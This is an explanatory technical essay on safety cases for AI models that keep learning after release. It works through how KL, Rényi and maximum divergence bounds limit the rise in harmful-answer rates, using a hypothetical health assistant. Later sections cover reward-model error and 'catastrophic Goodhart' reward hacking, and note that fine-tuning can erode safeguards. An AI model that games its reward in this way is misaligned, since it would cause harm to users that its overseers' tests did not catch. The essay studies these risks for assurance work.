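# Divergence bounds as premises in safety cases for adaptive AI systems

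## What is a safety case, and why do updating models strain it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft, and developers of large AI models have taken an interest in them since 2024. But many AI systems keep learning after release, so a safety case for the tested model may not hold for the model users have a month later. One way to carry the case forward is to show that the newer model's outputs stay statistically close to those of an earlier model that has already had a risk assessment. A divergence bound is a claim that the distance between the two models does not exceed a stated number. It is only one of several premises in the safety case, and the others need their own evidence.

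### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe the change as a shift from compliance to goals, in which the regulator sets the goal and the operator has to argue that the system meets it. They acknowledge that industries adopted the method largely on face validity, that critics point to a lack of robust evidence that it works as regulation, and that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork. The method has nevertheless spread to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

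A common layout for a safety case has three parts, which are claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines all three. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts bearing on the claim. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, the claim might be that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The evidence might be a log of test flights at the same wind speed, and the argument would be that a drone that stayed stable on those flights will stay stable today.

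A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in this argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the source of the drone claim, gives the example that wind shear or turbulence may occur at higher altitudes. This doubt remains even if the flight log is accurate, because it concerns the step from log to claim. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends writing such doubts into the case and developing each into a small argument that confirms or refutes it, partly to guard against confirmation bias. A defeater that is not refuted need not invalidate the case, because the developer can change the system to mitigate it or, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) allows, reframe it as a residual doubt.

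If a system's harms must be rare, the top claim of its safety case has to include a number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, reserve "assurance" for a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, such as once in a million demands. They do not use the term for work that only makes a system more reliable. They treat risk as severity times frequency, so once the severity of a harm is fixed, the safety case has to bound only its frequency. The highest frequency that a safety case allows is its tolerance.

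### What an update does to the evidence

Suppose a company runs a health-information assistant, a language model that answers questions from the public about symptoms and medicines. It handles one million questions a day, and the company retrains it every night. The safety case sets a tolerance of one harmful answer in 100,000, or ten a day at this volume.

Before launch, the company tested the assistant and found its risk acceptable. Those results describe one set of model parameters. After the first night's training, the assistant runs on different parameters, which the tests did not cover. Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems, which change through fine-tuning, retraining, fresh data and new tools. They write that these changes "invalidate static evidence". If the assistant runs on another firm's model, that firm can also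 update it without notice.

The company also cannot assume that a well-meant update is harmless. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) review earlier findings that fine-tuning can quickly erode a model's safeguards even when nobody intends harm. They also discuss the older problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while it learns a new one. They conclude that without some guarantee given in advance, each update to a safety-critical system calls for complete re-evaluation, which is often impractical because of computing demands, delay or missing data.

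Retesting the assistant after every retraining would be impractical. Even if testers find no harmful answers, they need about 300,000 independently sampled answers to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 100,000. At one minute per answer, a clinician would need 5,000 hours to read them, and the next retraining is a day away. An automated judge would cost far less, but the safety case would then have to account for the judge's errors.

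Safety cases do accommodate change. Feakins and colleagues insist that a safety case is a through-life document that engineers start during development and maintain until the system is retired, and they criticise much of the work on frontier AI for arguing only about the moment of deployment. In the older industries, though, the justification stays largely fixed between design changes, which are rare and have their own staff and budget. The assistant changes every night, so the company would like a cheap nightly check that lets it keep using the expensive evidence it already has.

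### Two measures of closeness

The company therefore fixes a reference model, the version whose risk it measured before launch, and compares every later version with it. Any later version is called the updated model, however many rounds of training separate it from the reference. The comparison is attractive because the company can read how likely each model is to give an answer from probabilities the models compute anyway, whereas a person or program has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

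For a given question, write $Q(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$, and $P(y)$ for the probability that the updated model gives it. The ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$ is 1 where the models agree and 2 where the update has doubled an answer's probability. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average logarithm of this ratio over the updated model's answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

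Maximum divergence, also called Rényi divergence of infinite order, is the largest value that the logarithm takes for any answer:

$$D_{\max}(P\,\|\,Q)=\max_y\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit of both is the nat.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers: "see a doctor" and a direct recommendation of a medicine. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the updated model with 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are −0.118 for the referral and 0.693 for the recommendation. Averaged over the updated model's answers, the KL divergence is 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693, or about 0.044 nats. The maximum divergence is 0.693 nats, the natural logarithm of 2. The KL divergence is about 0.037 nats if the models are swapped and the average is taken over the reference model's answers, so anyone who quotes a figure has to state its direction.

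If the reference instead gives the recommendation once in 1,000 times and the updated model gives it once in 100, its probability rises tenfold rather than doubling, and the maximum divergence rises to 2.3 nats. The KL divergence falls to 0.014 nats, because the average gives the recommendation a weight of only one in a hundred. An average can never exceed the largest value in it, so a limit on maximum divergence is also a limit on KL divergence, as *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also points out. But a limit on KL divergence does not guarantee the same limit on maximum divergence. The choice between the two measures matters a good deal because a safety case is usually about rare answers.

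### Where the idea of staying close comes from

The idea grew up in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, and its original purpose was steady progress. Safety came later. A policy in this field is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; for the assistant, the state is the question and the action is the answer. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worried that a learner which jumps to a new policy on the strength of approximate value estimates can end up much worse than before. Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way. The learner mixes the old policy $\pi$ with the proposed one $\pi'$, giving the proposal a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the change in average reward $\eta$ then satisfies

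$$\eta(\pi_{\mathrm{new}})-\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is the average advantage of the proposal's actions in the states that the old policy visits, $\varepsilon$ is the largest such advantage or disadvantage in any single state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. For small steps, the gain grows with $\alpha$ and the penalty with $\alpha^2$, so if $\mathbb{A}$ is positive, a small enough step is certain to help. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains the reasoning behind the penalty. Similar policies lead to similar states, so value estimates made under one are a good guide to the other.

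Mixtures of policies are awkward to work with. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the guarantee to arbitrary policies by replacing $\alpha$ with a distance between the old and new policies, expressed through KL divergence (in the reverse direction, averaged over the old policy's actions). Its theorem uses the largest KL divergence in any state. Bounding the divergence in every state would impose too many constraints to enforce, so the practical algorithm limits the average over states instead, which the paper calls a heuristic. In its experiments, limiting the average worked about as well as limiting the maximum. But those experiments measured reward in simulated locomotion and Atari games, so they are poor evidence about a harm that arises in one state out of thousands.

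Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought safety in explicitly. Each action now carries a cost as well as a reward, and the total discounted cost should stay under a limit $d$. If the average KL divergence of an update is at most $\delta$, they prove that the new policy's cost is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ plays the part of $\varepsilon$ for costs. This is a real guarantee and a very loose one. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\delta$ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times $\varepsilon_C$. If no single step can cost more than 1, the total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty once $\varepsilon_C$ passes about 0.07.

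Language-model training later adopted the practice of keeping an updated model close to an earlier one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that proximal policy optimization, a successor to the trust-region method, replaces the hard KL constraint with a penalty or a clipped objective. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to maximize the predicted reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the starting model. The model can still drift further whenever the gain in predicted reward exceeds the added penalty, so the penalty does not set a limit on divergence. Prinster and colleagues observe that developers usually tune the permitted divergence by trial and error. A value chosen this way is not based on how much harm would be tolerable.

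These theorems also fall short of what a safety case would use them for. Prinster and colleagues state the general idea in the form a safety engineer would want, with the new policy's risk at most the reference's risk plus a penalty that grows with divergence. In the theorems above, however, the divergence penalty covers only the error from visiting a different mix of states. The penalty has a factor of $\gamma$, which is zero for an assistant that answers one question and stops, so in that case the penalty disappears. The expected cost of the new policy's own actions remains, and Achiam and colleagues control it separately with cost estimates, without inferring it from closeness. A safety case needs a different mathematical result to argue that a new policy is safe because it is close to the reference, with no fresh judgement of its answers.

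### The argument in numbered form

For the health assistant, the argument from closeness runs as follows.

1. The reference model gives a harmful answer with probability at most $p$.
2. The harmful event is the same fixed set of answers, for each question, whichever model is answering.
3. On the questions that the assistant meets in use, the divergence of the updated model from the reference is at most a stated number $D$.
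4. The number $D$ is a verified bound, one that holds by proof or by construction under stated assumptions, and not a sample estimate from a finite number of answers.
5. Therefore the updated model gives a harmful answer with probability no higher than the tolerance of one in 100,000.

Each premise is open to ordinary defeaters. The testers may have missed a type of harm, or users may start asking about a drug that came on the market after testing ended.

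The "therefore," however, is a mathematical inference, so if it is invalid, further testing of the assistant will not repair it. It needs an inequality that uses $p$ and $D$ to put an upper limit on the updated model's risk. The inequality has to fit the kind of divergence, its direction, and whether $D$ holds for every question or only on average. The limit must also be at or below the tolerance. For example, if the reference model already gives one harmful answer in 100,000, the limit exceeds the tolerance for any $D$ above zero. In Assurance 2.0, a recent version of the claims-and-evidence method, conditions like these would enter the case as side claims, which *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines as additional justification or assumptions in support of an argument. Leaving them out makes the inference look like common sense, and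 the two-answer example, where the KL divergence fell while the rare answer became ten times as likely, is a reason to distrust common sense here.

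## What does a divergence bound say about a harmful event?

A bound on KL divergence limits the updated model's probability of harm, written $q$ from here on, as the argument from closeness requires. This limit is the tightest possible without further assumptions, but it is very weak for rare harms. Suppose the health assistant's reference model gives one harmful answer in a million, a tenth of the tolerated rate. An updated model at a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from it may give as many as one harmful answer in 84.

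### From KL divergence to a probability of harm

Let $H$ be the set of harmful answers to a question, so that $p=Q(H)$ and $q=P(H)$. (The small letters do not match the capitals, because $p$ already stands for the reference model's risk.) Now suppose an observer sees only a label, "harmful" or "harmless", in place of each answer. Merging the answers in this way cannot raise the KL divergence, because any difference between the models that shows in the labels was already there in the answers. This is the data-processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give for a whole family of divergences that includes KL. In the sum that defines KL divergence, the harmful answers together contribute at least $q\ln(q/p)$ and the harmless ones at least $(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$. An updated model within $D$ nats of the reference must therefore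 satisfy

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;D$$

The left-hand side is zero at $q=p$ and increases as $q$ rises above $p$. If $D$ is below $\ln(1/p)$, exactly one value of $q$ above $p$ makes the two sides equal, and this is the highest probability of harm that the KL limit allows. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find the worst case for a learner that is unsure of its environment. The equation has no simple formula for its solution, but a computer can solve it quickly by bisection. If $D$ is $\ln(1/p)$ or more, the limit allows a harm probability of 1. For a one-in-a-million harm, this threshold is about 13.8 nats.

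An updated model can reach this limit by multiplying the reference model's probability of every harmful answer by $q/p$ and that of every harmless answer by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The log ratio then has only two values, one for each label, so merging the answers within each label does not reduce the KL divergence, which equals the left-hand side exactly. For the assistant at 0.1 nats, each harmful answer becomes about 11,900 times as likely and each harmless answer 1.2 per cent less likely. The harmless answers keep their frequencies relative to one another, so a reviewer who read only those would not notice the change.

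For a KL limit of 0.1 nats, the equation gives these values:

| Reference probability $p$ | Highest updated probability $q$ | Increase | Harmful answers per million, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.7% | 37-fold | 1,000 → 37,500 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 11,900-fold | 1 → 11,900 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.7% | 6.8 million-fold | 0.001 → 6,800 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5% | 4.7 billion-fold | 0.000001 → 4,700 |

The reference model in the last row is a billion times safer than the one in the first, but the limit is only eight times lower. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this holds generally: under a fixed KL limit, the highest probability that an update can give to a rare action shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln(1/p)$. Using $D/\ln(1/p)$ as a quick estimate gives too low a limit. For the one-in-a-million harm, it gives 0.7 per cent when the true limit is 1.2 per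 cent, so the limit in a safety case has to come from solving the equation itself.

The limit is weak because the divergence is an average over all answers. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to 1.2 per cent, the log probability ratio is 9.4 nats for each harmful answer, but harmful answers make up only 1.2 per cent of the average, so they contribute 0.112 nats. Harmless answers become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.012 nats and brings the total to 0.1.

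The same inequality also gives the smallest KL divergence that a given change requires. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to find how far training must move a model before rare correct solutions to mathematical problems become common. For the assistant, a tenfold rise in the probability of harm, from one in a million to one in 100,000, requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.000014 nats. To rule out this rise using KL divergence alone, a company has to keep the update below that figure, which is about 7,000 times smaller than 0.1 nats.

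KL divergence gives full protection only when the reference model assigns the harmful event a probability of exactly zero. Every update with a finite KL divergence must then also assign it zero, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes in a proof about rewards. But a language model's output layer normally gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, so an exact zero requires a hard block on the outputs. Total variation distance, the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any event, is of little use here, since a KL divergence of 0.1 nats guarantees only that the gap is at most 22 percentage points.

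The inequality also holds for averages over many questions. KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that the divergence between two averaged distributions is at most the average of the divergences between the original pairs. The company can therefore use averages for $p$, $q$ and $D$, provided it takes all three over the same mix of questions. The result then limits only the average harm, most of which may come from a few questions.

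### Limits on the ratio itself

Maximum divergence applies to every answer separately, and its conversion takes one line. If no answer has become more than $e^k$ times as likely, adding up the harmful answers gives

$$q\le e^{k}p$$

At $k=0.1$, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most about 1.1 in a million. The assistant's tolerance allows a tenfold rise, so $k$ can be as large as $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

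Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply this result to a different harm, a model reproducing copyrighted work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model trained without access to that work, and call the model near access-free if its divergence from the safe model is at most $k$ on every prompt. If the divergence is maximum divergence, no event, including a close copy of the work, is more than $2^k$ times as likely as under the safe model. The base is 2 because they measure divergence in bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so the assistant's 2.3 nats would be 3.3 bits.

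They prove a KL version as well, but it comes with a condition. The log ratio, for answers drawn from the updated model, must stay close to its mean. If it falls outside the range $(1\pm\eta)$ times the mean with probability at most $\delta$, then, converted to nats,

$$q\le e^{(1+\eta)D}\,p+\delta$$

Vyas and colleagues say that the KL version needs "slightly stronger assumptions", but for a rare harm the extra assumption is substantial. In the earlier worst case at 0.1 nats, the log ratio is 9.4 for 1.2 per cent of answers and −0.012 for the rest. If the range is wide enough to include 9.4, the exponential factor raises the limit to 1.2 per cent. If the range is narrower, $\delta$ alone raises it that far. The lemma is correct, but it does not lower the worst-case risk. To meet the tolerance with a narrow range, the company would have to show that fewer than one answer in 100,000 has a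 log ratio outside it. That claim about rare answers is about as hard to support as the company's original claim.

KL and maximum divergence are two members of the Rényi family. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, Rényi divergence is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y P(y)^\alpha\, Q(y)^{1-\alpha}$$

The higher the order, the more weight the sum gives to answers whose probability has grown most. van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence never falls as the order rises, with KL at order 1 and maximum divergence at infinite order. Between those ends, the harmful event obeys

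$$q\le\left(e^{D_\alpha}\,p\right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

*RDP-GAN* (2020) uses the bound in this form, and Mironov's *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) calls it "probability preservation". As the order approaches 1, the exponent approaches 0 and the bound on the event's probability approaches 1, so the formula is useless for KL divergence, which needs the separate equation above.

At order 2 the bound becomes $q\le e^{D_2/2}\sqrt{p}$. This can never meet the assistant's tolerance, even at zero divergence, since the square root of one in a million is one in 1,000. Merging the answers directly gives a sharper limit at this order:

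$$q\le p+\sqrt{(e^{D_2}-1)\,p\,(1-p)}$$

At 0.1 nats it allows 0.033 per cent, which is far below the 1.2 per cent for KL but still 33 times the tolerance. Higher orders help much more. At order 11, for example, the general formula meets the tolerance with a divergence of up to 1.15 nats.

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain the difference in terms of the log ratio. KL divergence controls only the mean of the log ratio, whereas limiting a rare event requires control of all its moments. But they think a hard ceiling on the ratio is too restrictive for many problems. One of their examples is a model fitted to 124 failure times of lithium-ion batteries, very few of them early. Any finite bound on the maximum divergence would exclude the alternative they wanted to test, in which very early failures are more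 common than the model predicts, by a factor that grows without limit as the failure time approaches zero.

The assistant has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a new medicine comes on the market and the updated model names it in half its answers to some question, where the reference model gave such an answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The maximum divergence is then 45 nats, even though the company wants this change. If one question in 10,000 is of this kind, these questions add only about 0.002 nats to the average KL divergence. A bound on the average therefore allows rare changes whether they are useful or harmful. A bound on the maximum restricts both kinds, so a company that adopts one should expect to refuse some good updates.

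### The direction of the average

All the KL figures so far average over the updated model's answers. Reversing the roles, so that the average runs over the reference model's answers, changes the merged inequality to

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;D$$

When $p$ is tiny, the first term is close to zero and $q$ can reach about $1-e^{-D}$. When $D$ is 0.1 nats, that is 9.5 per cent, or 95,000 harmful answers a day for the assistant. Making the reference model safer does not help. Even if it never gives a harmful answer, the updated model may still do so 9.5 per cent of the time, because the divergence is an average over the reference model's answers, and none of those are harmful.

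Trust-region policy optimization limits divergence in this direction. Russo points out that such a constraint penalizes the new policy for dropping actions that the old one took, which keeps the policy varied. It does much less to discourage new actions.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) considers training in which a model chooses among strategies to maximize its reward minus $\beta$ times $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{updated})$. If the highest-reward strategy has reference probability $\nu$ and its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least $\beta(1-\nu)/\epsilon$, its updated probability is at least $1-\epsilon$. The required lead is finite however small $\nu$ is. Smaller shifts can be calculated from the paper's formula for the optimum. For example, if there are two strategies and the one with the higher reward has a reference probability of one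 in a million, a lead of $1.01\beta$ is enough to raise its probability to 1 per cent. If the penalty instead uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{updated}\,\|\,\text{reference})$, the lead has to be about 9.2 times the penalty's coefficient.

A developer may still end up with the weaker direction for practical reasons. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) deals with a learner that is given recorded demonstrations from a safe expert but has no access to the expert's probabilities. It can estimate the divergence that averages over the expert's actions, but not the one that averages over its own. A company would be in the same position if it could reach its reference model only through another firm's service, which returned text without probabilities. The assistant's company holds both models and can compute either divergence.

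The literature uses the names "forward" and "reverse" KL inconsistently. Russo calls the trust-region constraint "reverse" KL, while *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* calls the same direction "forward".

For a reference risk of one in a million, the four measures compare as follows:

| Limit on | Highest $q$ at 0.1 nats | Largest limit that keeps $q$ at or below one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
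| KL, reference to updated: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ | 9.5% | 0.0000067 nats |
| KL, updated to reference: $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ | 1.2% | 0.000014 nats |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.033% | 0.000081 nats |
| Maximum divergence | 0.00011% | 2.3 nats |

### Tokens, answers and sessions

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and software often reports divergence per token. Harm usually belongs to the whole answer. The chain rule connects the two levels. The KL divergence between the models' answers is the sum of the divergences between their next-token choices, averaged over the text that the updated model writes:

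$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\,|\,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that comes before token $t$. If the assistant's answers are 300 tokens long, an average of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30 nats per answer. That is more than twice the 13.8 nats at which a one-in-a-million harm can become certain, so the limit does not rule out that outcome. Keeping the whole answer within 0.000014 nats would require an average below about 0.00000005 nats per token.

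Limits on the ratio also add up across tokens, but without the averaging. *Shifted Composition III* (2024) explains that the KL chain rule takes an expectation over earlier steps, while the rule for Rényi divergences takes the worst case. If no token can become more than $e^k$ times as likely, whatever text came before it, then no 300-token answer can become more than $e^{300k}$ times as likely. Keeping such an answer within a factor of ten therefore means letting no token's probability rise by more than about 0.8 per cent. This calculation is cautious, since few answers would take the full increase at every token, but without further evidence the safety case has to use it.

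For per-token figures, direction depends on both which model writes the text and which model's probabilities weight the next token. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) distinguishes the combinations. In on-policy distillation, a common training method, the model under training writes the text, but the other model's probabilities weight each next token. The resulting sum is not the KL divergence between whole answers in either direction, so neither of the conversions above applies to it.

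The same issue arises with whole sessions. Suppose a user asks 20 questions. If each harmful answer does its damage alone, the chance of at least one harmful answer is at most $20q$, and the limit per answer remains useful. But some harms come from a combination of answers, as when a user pieces together a dangerous dosing schedule from replies that look harmless one by one. The relevant output is then the whole session, and the permitted ratio is $e^{20k}$. With $k$ at 2.3 nats, which was strict enough for single answers, the ratio is about 10²⁰.

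Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, gives an extreme case as an objection to near access-freeness. He proves that for any $k$ above zero, there is a way to train a model that stays within $k$ bits of pure coin-flipping on every prompt and still reveals its entire training set. Each reply may leak up to $k$ bits, and a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the data with probability above 0.99. The construction is artificial, but it shows why the company has to state the assistant's divergence limit for the same unit, whether answer or session, in which it defines the harm.

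### Would training approach the worst case?

The limits above don't depend on how the updated model was produced. A critic might fairly reply that nobody trains a health assistant to be harmful, so an update is unlikely to diverge from the original model only by making harmful answers more likely.

Some updates stay far from the worst case. Suppose the company changes the assistant only by discarding answers that fail some check and drawing again until one passes. van Erven and Harremoës show that this conditioning gives the same divergence at every order, equal to minus the logarithm of the pass rate. If 90 per cent of the reference's answers pass, both the KL and the maximum divergence are 0.105 nats, and the probability of any harm can rise by at most about 11 per cent. In the worst case, nearly the same KL divergence accompanied an 11,900-fold rise. As Russo explains, fine-tuning a model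 on its own successful answers aims at this kind of filtered distribution, though a trained network only approximates it.

Ordinary reward training with a KL penalty, by contrast, would produce the worst case if only harmful answers were rewarded. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{R/\lambda}$, where $R$ is the answer's reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When the reward is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for all others, this is exactly the reweighted model that attains the KL limit. With $\lambda$ at about 0.106, the assistant's probability of harm rises from one in a million to 1.2 per cent, with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. Nobody would choose that reward on purpose, but a learned reward model can have errors, and human raters might, for instance, prefer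 a confident recommendation of a medicine to a cautious referral.

How far such an error can push the model depends on how large the reward can get. *SAGE* (2026) proves that if only a rare set of outputs earns any reward, and no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, then at the ideal optimum no event's probability moves by more than $(e^{R_{\max}/\lambda}-1)\,p$, where $p$ is the reference probability of the rewarded set. *SAGE* treats this as a drawback because training can then do little to make rare successes common, but it helps a safety case because the same reasoning keeps rare harms rare. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.44, the assistant's harm stays within its tolerance at the ideal optimum. The guarantee applies only to that exact optimum, which real training approximates.

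Unbounded rewards remove this protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and error. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. The policy raises the total probability of outputs with reward above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. Average reward then rises by about $c$, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If the extreme rewards come from error alone, the policy is no more useful than the original model, an outcome the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. If error and usefulness are instead independent and both light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty makes the model ever more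 useful.

They then tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched directly for text with extreme reward. If a policy produced the highest-reward text from this search 1 per cent of the time, it would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

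Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies exist, but training need not find them. Under an ordinary penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow without limit. A bounded reward prevents the problem. They consider the risk more serious when developers cap the KL divergence or steer it towards a fixed target, because once the divergence reaches that level, the easiest way to raise the reward is to make the errors more extreme. They also concede that the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Earlier experiments by other researchers found that optimizing too hard for a learned reward made models worse, even though reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because error and usefulness are linked.

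The theorem concerns average reward, so it does not contradict using KL divergence to bound the probability of a fixed event. In the theorem's construction, extreme outputs become rarer as the threshold rises, and their probability may well fall below the tolerance set for the assistant. The theorem is a problem for a safety case mainly when a harm's severity is unbounded, because limiting its frequency is then not enough.

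Their search result is a bigger problem for the assistant's safety case than the theorem is. The text it found had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the starting model, so it would never have turned up in testing. Yet an update with a divergence of only 0.1 nats could raise that probability to 7.5 in 100,000, well above the tolerance. The reward in that experiment gave little incentive for such an update. If a company takes comfort from this, its safety case has to include evidence about its reward model and training method as a premise alongside the divergence bound.

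## Is the reference model's own risk known?

A divergence bound limits how far the updated model's risk $q$ can rise above the reference model's risk $p$, so it offers no protection until someone has measured $p$. Every conversion from divergence to risk takes $p$ as an input, and if $p$ might be 1, so might $q$. Even if the health assistant's company proved that last night's update changed nothing, it would know only that the new model is as dangerous as the old one. A developer can establish a low $p$ by testing, but showing that $p$ is below one in a million takes about three million test answers, all of them harmless. Newer methods estimate rare harms from far fewer samples, but none yet gives the guaranteed upper limit on $p$ that the safety case needs.

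### What a clean test supports

Suppose the company freezes the reference model, draws $n$ independent answers to the kinds of questions users ask, and finds none of them harmful. If the true risk is $p$, a clean run like this has probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the largest $p$ for which that probability is still 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

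The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 per cent between the two ends and changes the 3 to 3.7. A safety case needs only the upper end, so the one-sided version is enough.

| Upper limit on $p$ | Clean answers needed | Reading time at one minute each | The assistant's traffic for |
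|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 50 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 500 hours | 43 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5,000 hours | 7 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 50,000 hours | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 50 million hours | 8 years |

Three million answers are easy to generate, but a clinician would need most of a career to read them. For risks below about 10⁻⁵, the only realistic option is to have an automated judge assess the answers, even though it will make some errors.

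Ten thousand test answers with no harmful ones support only the claim that the reference model's risk is below 3 in 10,000. That bound is 30 times the assistant's tolerance of one in 100,000, so the argument from closeness fails even before divergence is considered. If the company still limits the KL divergence to 0.1 nats, the updated model may give a harmful answer 2.8 per cent of the time. No amount of testing can justify that limit, because the reference risk would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁸ to keep the updated model's risk $q$ within the tolerance.

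Under maximum divergence, extra testing does allow larger updates. With a limit of $k$ nats, the company needs $300{,}000\,e^k$ clean answers to stay within its tolerance. So 600,000 clean answers allow an update that doubles the risk, and three million allow one that raises it tenfold.

The model must also be much safer than the claim to be likely to pass the test. If its true risk is one in a million, it has only a 5 per cent chance of giving three million answers without a harmful one. For a 90 per cent chance of passing, its true risk must be about one in 28 million. A test that allows one harmful answer needs about 4.7 million answers instead of three million. But if the company retrains the model to remove a fault, the count restarts from zero.

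### The older argument from software reliability

Engineers faced this testing problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) in response to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, as they recall in a 2011 retrospective. By the rule above, testing for that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of how reliability grows as engineers remove faults. They concluded that combining the evidence raises the level of reliability an engineer can justify, but not enough to show that a system meets such requirements.

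Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to a similar conclusion. They also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program and a system runs them together so that a fault in one need not make the whole system fail. Claims of very high reliability for such a system assume that the versions fail independently, and they argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such low failure rates.

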